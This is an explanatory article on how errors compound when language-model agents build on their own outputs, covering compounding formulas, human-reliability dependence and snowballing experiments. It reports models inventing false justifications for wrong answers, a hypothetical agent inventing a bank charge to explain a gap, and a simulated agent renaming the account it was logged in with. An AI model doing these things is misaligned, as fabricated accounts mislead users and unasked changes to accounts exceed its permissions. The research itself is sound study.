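# Error propagation when language-model agents build on their own earlier outputs

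## How an agent reads its own output, and what dependence between actions means

A language-model agent is a program that has a language model carry out a task in steps. At each step the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a search, reads the result and chooses again. As the task gets longer, more of what the model reads is text it wrote earlier, including its mistakes. Researchers who study error propagation try to find out whether one wrong step makes the next more likely to go wrong, by how much, and how often the agent detects its mistakes. Machine-learning researchers took this up when agents began to run for many steps at a time, decades after engineers began studying much the same question about human error in nuclear power plants.

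### The loop

An agent runs on a language model, a function that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and applies the function again. The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that this procedure has no separate memory. The model has to form any plans or concepts it uses anew in each calculation, from the text so far.

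The agent adds an outer loop. Its context, the text the model reads before producing its next output, starts with instructions and a task. The model writes text that includes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the model then reads the whole context, including its own earlier text, before writing again. Each pass through this loop is called a step. Markers in the context usually show which passages the model wrote, but nothing marks which of those passages are wrong.

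Suppose an agent has to reconcile ten invoices with a single bank payment. At each step it opens one invoice, writes down the amount and adds it to a running total. The first invoice is for 800. The second is for 1,540, but the agent writes 1,450, so its total is 2,250 instead of 2,340. At step 3 it takes 2,250 from its notes and adds the third amount without rechecking the second invoice. Even if it makes no more mistakes, the final total will be 90 too low. It is harder to predict what the agent will do when it finds that the payment doesn't match. It might reopen invoice 2 and read the amount correctly, misread it as 1,450 again because that figure is already in its notes, or invent a bank charge of 90 to explain the gap.

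### How long a run lasts if the steps are independent

The simplest model of a long run ignores all of this. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it, and that nobody repairs a mistake. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and a run of n steps is free of error with probability p^n. To find the length at which half of all runs are still clean, set p^n equal to 0.5, take logarithms and divide:

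n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The half-success length is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. For small error rates, ln(p) is very nearly minus the error rate, so the half-success length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and cutting the error rate tenfold makes it about ten times as long.

A 50 percent success rate is a lenient standard for bookkeeping. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula, ln(s)/ln(p), for the number of steps an agent can run at any required success rate s, where p is its accuracy per step. If 90 percent of runs have to be free of errors, an agent with p = 0.99 can run for ten steps, which is just enough for the invoices. Sinha and colleagues find the formula encouraging because small gains in accuracy lengthen the run a great deal when p is already close to 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles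 the half-success length, though the difference would hardly be noticeable on a test of single steps.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much more pessimistic. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide saying that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, are doomed. LeCun (2024) explained his reasoning in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard a year later. All possible sequences of tokens form a tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 - e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun argued that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate it, and that only a major redesign would fix the problem. He was still making this argument in September 2025, according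 to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

LeCun's n is the number of tokens, while for an agent n is the number of steps, each of which may run to hundreds of tokens, but the algebra is the same. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with a 1 percent error rate per token, half of all answers would have gone wrong by about 70 tokens, or some fifty words. Language models write longer correct passages than that, so either e is far below 1 percent or the formula leaves something out. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up and add long lists of numbers in a single turn, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 2,176 of these operations with at least 80 percent accuracy. If the formula held exactly, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per operation.

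The argument assumes that the chance of error is constant and independent of what came before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Miranda accepts the algebra but argues that these assumptions should be tested. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on how e is defined. Suppose a model writes 1,450 and on the next line replaces it with 1,540. If the wrong token counts as leaving the tree of correct answers, the formula fails for any model that sometimes corrects itself. If it doesn't, e counts only the mistakes that the model never repairs. The formula then avoids that problem, but nobody can say how large e is without first measuring how often models recover.

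### Dependence between one person's actions

To estimate the chance of an accident, nuclear risk analysts need the probability that an operator gets several things wrong in succession. The obvious calculation, as with p^n, multiplies the separate error probabilities. Swain and Guttmann (1980) considered this unsafe in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. In their example, three tasks have error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. Multiplying these gives a 1.5 in 100 million chance of failing all three, which they call unbelievably low for most human activities. Allowing for weak dependence between the first two tasks and strong dependence between the last two raises the chance to about 3 in 100,000, well over a thousand times higher.

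Their method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories, and the final edition of the handbook appeared in 1983. THERP starts from the basic error probability k, the chance that a person fails a task when no earlier failure influences it. It then asks for the conditional error probability c, the chance of failing that task given that the person has just failed the one before. If the two are equal, the tasks are independent. If c is higher, the tasks are positively dependent, and THERP moves the probability from k some part of the way toward 1. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce the handbook's five equations to one, which with the degree of dependence a written as a fraction reads:

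c = a + (1 - a)k

This gives k when a = 0 and certain failure when a = 1. The handbook lists three intermediate values of a, which give the following results for a task that a person fails one time in a hundred.

| Dependence | a | c when k = 0.01 | Chance of failing both tasks, each with k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.010 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.060 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 0.151 | about 1 in 660 |
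| High | 0.5 | 0.505 | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 1 in 100 |

In the high-dependence row, c = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. Someone who normally gets this task right 99 times in 100 now gets it wrong about half the time because of the failure just before it.

When k is small, c is almost equal to a. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) therefore lets analysts use the round figures 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 whenever k is 0.01 or less. For agents, this means that a better model with a lower k will make its first mistake later, but will do hardly any better on the step after that mistake unless a falls too.

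Swain and Guttmann set the values on this scale by judgment, not measurement. They first tried spacing them evenly, at about a quarter, a half and three quarters, but even low dependence then changed the results too much, so they chose values that gave believable results. Yang and Park find no documented technical basis for these numbers, which the field has used unchanged for over four decades. Analysts also use judgment to pick the level of dependence for each pair of tasks. According to the handbook, they should expect more dependence between actions that are close together in time and space or that serve the same function.

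One of its illustrations is similar to the invoice case. A man fills in his own tax return and then checks the arithmetic. If he adds the column from the top down, as he did the first time, Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence between the work and the check. If he adds from the bottom up, they assign low dependence. They don't assign zero dependence, because he may have written a 3 that looks like an 8, and if he misread it once he is likely to misread it again. If he waits a day before checking, the second round of arithmetic is practically independent of the first, though if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction he will probably misunderstand it again.

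Dependence does most of its harm in checks of this kind. Since k is by definition the error rate on a record without earlier failures, a does not affect when the first mistake occurs, and p^n (with p = 1 - k) still gives the chance of a run with no mistakes. The value of a matters only after the first mistake. Suppose the invoice agent misreads one amount in 100 and then rereads the invoice to check each one. If the second reading is independent of the first, one amount in 10,000 stays wrong. Under high dependence, about one in 200 does, and under complete dependence the second reading catches none of the errors.

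Two features of the human method need care when applied to software. THERP assumes that only the immediately preceding task influences the current one, a simplification the handbook describes as not entirely valid. This assumption is even harder to defend for an agent, which may still have all of step 2 in view at step 9. The handbook also covers only positive dependence. It notes that people sometimes take extra care after a slip, which would push c below k, but treats such cases as rare in a power plant.

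The third feature concerns causes. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, sums up the usual assumption as "error begets error" and distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Dependence is direct when the first failure itself affects the second task, and indirect when a shared influence, such as stress, affects both tasks. The distinction matters a good deal for an agent because the two kinds need different remedies, though Swain and Guttmann saw little practical use in it. If a poor scan has blurred all ten invoices, the agent will misread several of them whatever its notes contain, so wiping the notes would not help.

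### What the success rates of long runs leave open

Researchers have compared p^n with how often agents finish long tasks, and the formula has predicted too much success in some cases and too little in others. The comparison alone does not isolate dependence between actions, because differences in grading also affect it. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of linked tasks that call software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the tasks when they were given singly, which predicts success on about 35 percent of 20-task chains, but it succeeded on 72.7 percent. Some of the gap arises because a chain can succeed without passing every intermediate check required in the single tasks, but *APIFlow-Bench* attributes part of it to real competence.

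*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it should have completed 33.0 percent of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2 percent. The paper interprets shortfalls like this as a sign that errors are correlated, since an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. That may well happen, but correlation alone would raise the success rate on long tasks. If the average error rate per step stays fixed, concentrating the errors in some runs leaves more runs without any. The shortfall must therefore have another cause. The error rate may climb as the run goes on, as Sinha and colleagues observed, or the long tasks may be harder at each step.

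*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It expects outcomes to split between runs that go fine and runs that go badly wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also calls p^n only a baseline, because agents can succeed after an error and because dependence can move the true figure well above or below it. A success rate for whole runs combines all of these effects, so separating them requires looking at what an agent does after a known mistake.

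Swain and Guttmann usually assumed zero dependence between the separate steps of a written procedure once the operator had begun it, and high dependence when a person redid a sum in the same way. The invoice agent does both kinds of work. Opening invoice 3 is like moving to the next line of a checklist, while looking again at the 1,450 in its own notes is like adding the same column again from the top. The human comparison therefore doesn't settle in advance how strongly an agent's steps depend on each other. Anyone judging a long run needs to know how large a is between the agent's successive steps, whether those steps behave like the strongly dependent actions of a single human operator, and how often the agent finds and repairs its own error before anything else relies on it.

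## Deciding what counts as an error and how it can travel

The number of errors measured depends on what counts as a failed step. Suppose an agent adds up invoice amounts over ten steps, keeping a running total. At step 2 it reads an amount as 90 less than it is, and it adds correctly from then on. If a checker compares each running total with the true one, steps 2 to 10 all count as failures. If it tests only whether each total follows from the one before, step 2 is the only failure, and the eight later totals are wrong only because they carry that error forward.

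The two ways of counting errors give opposite results for dependence. Judged by the total, every step that follows a wrong step is also wrong, so c = 1 and dependence is complete. Judged by the addition, none of the eight steps after the slip fails, and nothing suggests any dependence. The first measure would show complete dependence even for a pocket calculator if someone had typed in the wrong second amount.

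### Scoring steps and scoring runs

An inherited error is a wrong result that the agent gets by carrying out a step correctly on a wrong earlier value. A new error is a mistake made at the step itself. Sinha and colleagues use a scoring rule that isolates new errors. They give a model a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. In the simplest version, each turn gives one word, and the model has to add that word's number to a running sum. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the change from the previous sum to the new one is right, even if the previous sum was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, which is the quantity p^n predicts.

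The share of runs without errors does not show by itself whether earlier errors make later ones more likely. Qwen3-32B, the best model in Sinha and colleagues' first experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. A constant accuracy of about 95 percent per turn would produce that result, and so would an accuracy that starts near 100 percent and then falls. Distinguishing these two cases requires measuring accuracy at each turn.

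Neither rule handles repairs well. Suppose the agent rereads invoice 2 at step 6 and adds the missing 90. Its total is now right, but it rose by 90 more than the amount of the sixth invoice, so the repair counts as a new error under the turn-by-turn rule. Under the clean-run rule, the run counts as failed from step 2 and the repair doesn't change that, a limitation that Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring how often an agent recovers therefore requires recording repairs separately.

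Engineers who design dependable computer systems distinguish errors from failures, so their vocabulary allows for an error being repaired before it causes a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applies these terms to agents, defining a fault as a candidate cause of an error, an error as a deviation in the system's state, and a failure as a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. The misreading of invoice 2 is then the fault, the wrong figure in the notes is the error, and there is no failure unless the agent reports the wrong total. In these terms, the nine wrong totals are one error that stays in the agent's state for nine steps. Even an agent that reports the right total can fail, for example by disclosing confidential data along the way, which is a safety failure.

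### Four routes to a later step

The simplest way for an error to travel is reuse. The agent takes 2,250 from its notes and builds on it, and the error carries forward even if every later step is correct. Reuse is common. In 74 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, a language-model annotator found that the agents had kept a wrong item and reused it.

An agent may also continue a pattern of mistakes. Developers first train a language model to predict which text is likely to come next, and a record full of mistakes may well continue with more. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a drawback of a model's ability to learn a task from a few correct examples in its context, since it may learn to make mistakes from wrong examples in the same way. The new errors need not involve the original wrong value. For example, the agent might misread invoice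 7 because its notes already contain misreadings of invoices 2, 4 and 5.

Third, the agent may be committed to an answer it has already stated. For example, it might invent the bank charge of 90 to explain the gap. Researchers call this snowballing when the model can recognise the supporting claim as false when asked about it separately.

Finally, an error can persist outside the context, in a file, a memory store or the environment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Clearing the agent's context would not have restored the account's original name.

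Each route leaves different traces, and each calls for a different test.

| Route | What it looks like in the invoice run | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of a wrong value | Later totals are 90 too low, but every addition is right | After someone corrects the one figure in the notes, later totals come out right |
| Continuation of a pattern | The agent misreads other, unrelated invoices | With a correct running total supplied, new errors still become more frequent as the notes contain more old ones |
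| Commitment to an answer | The agent defends 1,450 or invents a charge to explain the gap | In a fresh context, the same model rejects the claim it has just made |
| Storage outside the context | The wrong figure comes back in a new session | The error survives a cleared context and disappears when someone restores the file |

Pattern continuation is the hardest to isolate, because a history with more errors is usually also longer, and length alone can reduce accuracy. Sinha and colleagues therefore rewrite the history, keeping its length fixed and varying the share of wrong answers, starting from a "healed" version that has none. Any decline that remains with the healed history is due to length, and any further decline as they add errors is due to the errors. Deleting the history is a weaker test because it removes the length and the errors together.

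The routes can also combine. If the agent saves the wrong total to a file and reads it back the next day, the error has travelled first by storage and then by reuse.

### Why one slip could lead to many

One theory of why new errors might follow old ones comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert at work. The program learns a policy, a rule that selects an action for each state it encounters. Standard training methods assume that these states will resemble the recorded ones. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails because the program's own actions determine which states it encounters. For example, a program that lets its car drift toward the edge of the road has a view that may never appear in a careful driver's recordings. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025),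 in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat text generation as a special case of imitation learning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

Ross and Bagnell's mechanism differs slightly from the one Sinha and colleagues propose. In Sinha and colleagues' account, the model has learned that errors tend to follow errors, while Ross and Bagnell's learner has no guidance because it has seen no records containing errors. Under either account, we would expect c to be higher than k.

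Ross and Bagnell's bound takes only a few lines to derive. Consider a run of T steps in which each wrong step costs 1. Let e_t be the learner's error rate at step t of the expert's runs, and let e be the average of these rates, so that they add up to eT. The chance that the learner makes its first slip at step t is at most e_t. Training promises nothing about what happens next, so in the worst case every remaining step is wrong too, and the slip costs T - t + 1 steps including itself. The expected cost is therefore at most

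e_1 × T + e_2 × (T - 1) + ... + e_T × 1

If the error rate is the same at every step, the expected total loss is eT(T + 1)/2. If the rate varies, each slip still adds at most T to the loss, so the expected total is at most T × eT = eT^2. If slips didn't affect later steps, the expected total would be eT.

With e = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average if a mistake has no effect on later steps, and about 5 in the worst case. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles the first average to 0.2 but raises the worst-case average to about 20. On the scale used for human operators, the worst case is complete dependence that lasts until the end of the run. It gives an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes, but does not predict what a particular agent will do.

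The ceiling is reachable, at least for small e. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 - (1 - (1 - 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2

For small e this is close to eT(T + 1)/2. The same formula describes a program that should repeat one bit T times but copies its own previous output, flipping it by accident with probability e. After a flip, it copies the wrong bit until it flips again. Nearly all of its wrong outputs are inherited, and counting only the copying mistakes would give eT errors. Quadratic growth in errors is therefore not evidence of pattern continuation, since reuse can produce it too.

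### Training on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also showed how to bring the growth in extra cost back to linear. Let e now be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The extra cost of a T-step run is then at most uTe.

To prove it, they imagine runs in which the learner acts for some number of steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only when the learner departs from the expert at that step, and then by at most u. Departures happen at an average rate of e, because e is now measured on the states the learner actually visits. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes T of these moves, so the total added cost is at most uTe.

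The bound is linear only if u stays small as runs get longer. For the invoice agent, u probably stays small as long as an expert can simply reopen invoice 2. If the agent has already paid out the wrong amount, u may be large. When a single error can spoil the rest of the run, u is of order T and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to achieve a low error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. The learner performs the task, the expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on these examples and all the earlier ones. This cycle repeats, so the training data come to include the situations that the learner's own mistakes create.

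*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compares four ways of training a smaller "student" model to act as an agent. The histories it trains on come from either the student or a stronger "teacher" model, and so do the actions it learns to take. The researchers started all four versions of Qwen3-14B from the same 100 error-containing histories on each of three benchmarks. The version trained on the student's histories with the teacher's actions corrected the most errors and finished the most tasks. When starting from scratch, the two versions trained on the teacher's histories had done better than the version trained entirely on the student's own output. They lost this advantage when starting from the flawed histories, where all three did about equally well.

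### Exposure bias and the evidence for recovery

Researchers on text generation call the same problem exposure bias. In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, a language model predicts each next word after genuine text, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text. Bengio and colleagues and Ranzato and colleagues argued in 2015 that small errors could therefore accumulate as the text gets longer, and Ranzato's group proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. Researchers have since raised the same concern about reasoning models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst case of order eL^2, where L is the number of reasoning steps, for a student that learns each step only as a continuation of a teacher's earlier steps.

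He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether the accumulation happens. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either genuine text or its own. If exposure bias were serious, genuine openings should have led to much better continuations, with an advantage that grew with the length of the opening. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the advantage was about 1 percent or less, and it did not grow as openings lengthened from 20 to 60 words or in further trials at 80 and 100 words. Human raters preferred the continuations of genuine text by about 1 percent for quality and 3 percent for consistency, also with no clear trend.

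The score did fall when He and colleagues damaged the opening more heavily. Replacing 30 percent of the words with random ones lowered the score by about 10 percent, and shuffling the words lowered it by between 6 and 10 percent. The loss from shuffling shrank as the model kept writing, which they call self-recovery. They suggest that a model's ordinary mistakes leave it within its "comfort zone".

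This is good evidence against treating the worst case as the normal one, but it applies less to agents than it may seem to. The tests measured whether the text read well, and a Wikipedia article can continue acceptably in many ways. A ledger can't, because an agent's next entry after the 1,450 could be fluent and still be 90 short. He et al. note that a model that ignored its context altogether would pass their test, since nothing in the opening could affect its output.

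Models also do not always recover from their errors. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes a model that generates streams of stock-market messages. Over 500 messages, the gap between its output and the real data grew to 3.1 times its initial size. More standard training did not slow the growth, but training with a second model that judged whole sequences cut the accumulated excess by 26 percent.

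### When the quadratic cost disappears

Newer theory helps explain why many generators do better than the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners that only imitate recorded runs and never practise on states they reach themselves. The paper assumes training with the logarithmic loss, the penalty commonly used for language models, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct action.

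Foster and colleagues start from the chance that a run contains any mistake. The reward lost over a run cannot exceed T times that chance. Ross and Bagnell's reasoning shows only that the chance is at most eT, which is where the second factor of T comes from. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss limits the chance directly, by an amount that depends on the number of recorded runs and the variety of policies the learner could adopt, but not on T. The lost reward then grows in proportion to T, as with DAgger. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the share of total reward lost. The results for text generation were similar, though less clear.

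The older bound still holds when all we know about a learner is its error rate per step. The newer result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and to be able to represent the expert's behaviour. It also requires the expert to always act the same way in the same state. If the expert's choices vary, the number of recorded runs needed can again grow with T^2, unless they vary only a little or the expert can recover from a bad action with little loss. Human text is closer to this harder case, because people continue the same sentence in different ways.

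If the model cannot fully represent its target, errors can again build up with length. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained model with the best model its design allows. They prove that, for any training objective that sums a penalty over tokens, the trained model's gap to the target can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. One method avoids this, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

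Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reply that the growth comes from the distance measure that Rohatgi and colleagues chose. With the measure that ordinary training minimises, the factor stays constant, and length adds only to the error from limited data, which more data can reduce. However, a small misfit at each step still adds up over a long run, because on this measure the best model's own gap is a sum over all the steps.

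Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to interact with the environment during training, because it is bound to make some mistakes. Many current agents have done this through reinforcement learning on their own runs. Someone given a finished agent usually cannot check how far its training met any of these conditions, and has to find out by testing the agent on records that contain errors.

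## Testing whether the agent defends an answer it has already given

Suppose the invoice agent explains the gap of 90 with a bank charge that no document mentions. It may not know how such charges work. Or it may have added the charge only because its notes already contained a total that didn't match the payment, and would have rejected the idea if asked about it separately. Better information would help in the first case, but in the second the model already has the information it needs, and its earlier answer keeps it from using that information.

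To tell the cases apart, researchers ask a model a question, collect its answer and justification, and pick out the false claims in the justification. They then ask the same model about each claim in a new session, without the earlier text. If the model accepts the claim again, it probably doesn't know the claim is false. If it rejects the claim, ignorance can't explain the original error, and the model may have made the claim to justify its answer.

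Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2023 and later added Meta's LLaMA2-70B-chat. The term "snowballing" comes from their paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*.

### Questions that force a guess

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, designed so that a model could defend a wrong answer only with a false claim that is easy to check. One set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. All the numbers are prime, so a model that says no has to invent factors. Another asks whether a certain US state ever had a senator who attended a certain college. None did, so a model that says yes has to name someone who doesn't meet both conditions. The third lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another. The journey is never possible, so a model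 that says yes has to cite a flight that isn't on the list.

One of the numbers was 9791. GPT-4 answered that it is not prime because it is 13 × 751, but that product is 9763. In a fresh session, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and then whether it is divisible by 751. It correctly answered no both times.

A person would have to try all 25 primes up to 97 to show by trial division that 9791 is prime. Yet GPT-4 began 96 percent of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-3.5 began 98 percent of its answers that way. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers in its first token has to do the whole calculation in one pass. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that models of this kind cannot test primality or trace connections in one pass once the problem is large enough, unless some widely held conjectures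 in computer science are false. The model therefore has to guess, and once it has written "No", it will most likely go on to give a reason for that answer.

The guesses were often wrong, and the models usually rejected the supporting claims afterwards.

| Model | Wrong answers: primes | Senators | Flights | False claims rejected in a fresh session: primes | Senators | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
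| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 31% | 82% | 37% | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 87% | 88% | 93% | 74% | 94% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 50% | 53% | 97% | 87% | 97% | 97% |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-3.5 rejected 67 percent of its own false claims, GPT-4 87 percent and LLaMA2-70B-chat 94 percent. (The counts for GPT-3.5 on senators, 98 out of 153, come to 64 percent, not 69, which would lower its average by between one and two points.) The claims that the models accepted again look more like ignorance. GPT-3.5 accepted most of its false factors a second time. GPT-4 said that Willis Smith, a North Carolina senator, had attended Dartmouth College, and repeated this in the fresh session, although Smith never went there.

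On the scale used for human operators, these results are close to complete dependence. A wrong answer almost always led to a false justification, so c was near 1. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 very rarely corrected itself. If we use the 13 percent of claims that GPT-4 accepted in a fresh session to estimate k, a is also near 1. However, the design exaggerates the effect. Any justification of a wrong answer had to be false, so the model could avoid a second error only by retracting the first.

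A tendency to say no to every question about numbers could also explain the primality results, and more simply. A model with that tendency would seem to snowball every time, because "no" is the wrong answer to the original question but the right answer to both follow-up questions. GPT-4 came close to this pattern when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in March 2024. It said 98.8 percent of the primes were not prime and rejected 96.8 percent of its own factorisations. The explanation fails for senators and flights, where a model has to say yes first and no later to snowball. In the same rerun, GPT-4 got 76 percent of the flight questions wrong and rejected 93 percent of the routes it had made up. Adding some true claims to the follow-up questions would show whether a new model is just saying no to everything.

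Rejecting a bad factorisation in a fresh session also doesn't show that the model's first answer led to it. The model might reject it only because checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than finding a factor. To show that the first answer matters, an experimenter has to change, hide or delay it.

### Letting the model work before it answers

Zhang and colleagues delayed the answer by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, which usually leads a model to write out its reasoning first. The average error rate fell from 60 to 9 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 83 to 4 percent for GPT-4, but stayed at 67 percent for LLaMA2-70B-chat. The improvements suggest that answering first had caused most of the GPT models' errors. Some of the gain must come from the extra computation that written reasoning allows, and the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of having no earlier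 answer to defend.

A model could still commit to a false claim partway through its reasoning. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, listed a nonexistent flight to city C as the third, and based the rest of the route on it. It rejected that flight in a fresh session. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 made only 58 errors on 1,500 questions, but it supported 55 of them with claims that it later rejected.

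The prompt also worked less well on harder questions. When Zhang and colleagues put three problems into each question, for example by asking whether any of three numbers is not prime, the average error rate was 60 percent for GPT-3.5 and 57 percent for GPT-4. They read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers before working through the problems.

Changing how the program selects tokens made little difference. A higher temperature makes less likely tokens more common, which might have helped a model recover from a bad start, but GPT-4's error rate stayed between 81 and 84 percent. Beam search, which here kept ten candidate texts at once, favours the text that is most probable as a whole. It lowered LLaMA2-70B-chat's error rate on primes from 50 to 35 percent, raised it on senators from 53 to 73 percent, and did not change the average. Zhang and colleagues suspect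 the cause is that people correct their drafts before publishing them, so the training text contains few examples of writers correcting a mistake they had already written.

All three models are now several generations old. Current reasoning models reason at length before they answer, so a yes/no question no longer forces them to guess. Nobody seems to have published results for such models on these question sets, but the step-by-step results suggest they would get nearly all the single questions right. That is less reassuring for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's context already contains answers from earlier steps when it starts reasoning about the next one.

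Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) examine the same concern in models that read images. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, they ask whether a model that has described something absent from a picture is later misled by that description when it answers a related question.

### Hiding the first answer

A more direct test compares a model that can see its first answer with one that can't. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two figures for a city's latitude, then to make a final choice in a second turn. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead. The second turn also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50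 and 100 percent. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could have it agree, disagree or give no answer.

Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1 percent when it was visible. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the rates were 42.6 and 18.1 percent. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no new information about the city.

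The effect is easiest to isolate in the trials where the adviser gave no answer, because the model had no new information. In those trials, Gemma never changed an answer it could see, so its second answer depended entirely on its first. Roughly a quarter of its first answers were wrong, and all of them stayed wrong. GPT-4o changed only 0.7 percent of its answers when it could see them, compared with 35.2 percent when they were hidden.

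But a second look without the first answer isn't necessarily a better check. GPT-4o answered about 78 percent of these questions correctly, so about 22 in every 100 answers were wrong. If it changed 35 in every 100, at least 13 of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Hiding the first answer makes the second attempt more independent, but the model also loses whatever the first answer got right.

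Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma kept its answers merely by copying them. They gave it an easy task, choosing the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of these planted answers, compared with 8.8 percent of its own correct ones, so it was not merely copying. They then returned to the latitude task and told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. The bias disappeared, with changes in 33.2 percent of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. The bias apparently depended on the answer being presented as Gemma's own, which is how an agent's context normally labels its earlier text.

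### Early guesses in a long conversation

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied tasks in which a model has reason to revise its answer several times. They took 600 complete instructions, including programming tasks, database queries and word problems, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user reveals only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before then has to make up the missing numbers.

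All 15 models did worse in these conversations than with the full instruction, by 39 percent on average. The reasoning models did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 lost 36 percent and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39 percent. When Laban and Hayashi gave the models all the pieces at once as a list, they performed at 95 percent of the full-instruction level, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

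"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" attributes much of the drop in performance when instructions arrive over several turns to premature answers that the models then rely on too heavily. On the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when a model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Old assumptions also seemed to remain in later answers, since even the correct programs from these conversations were 27 percent longer than correct programs written from the full instruction. But the models chose when to make an attempt, so the early attempts may have come disproportionately from weaker models or harder problems.

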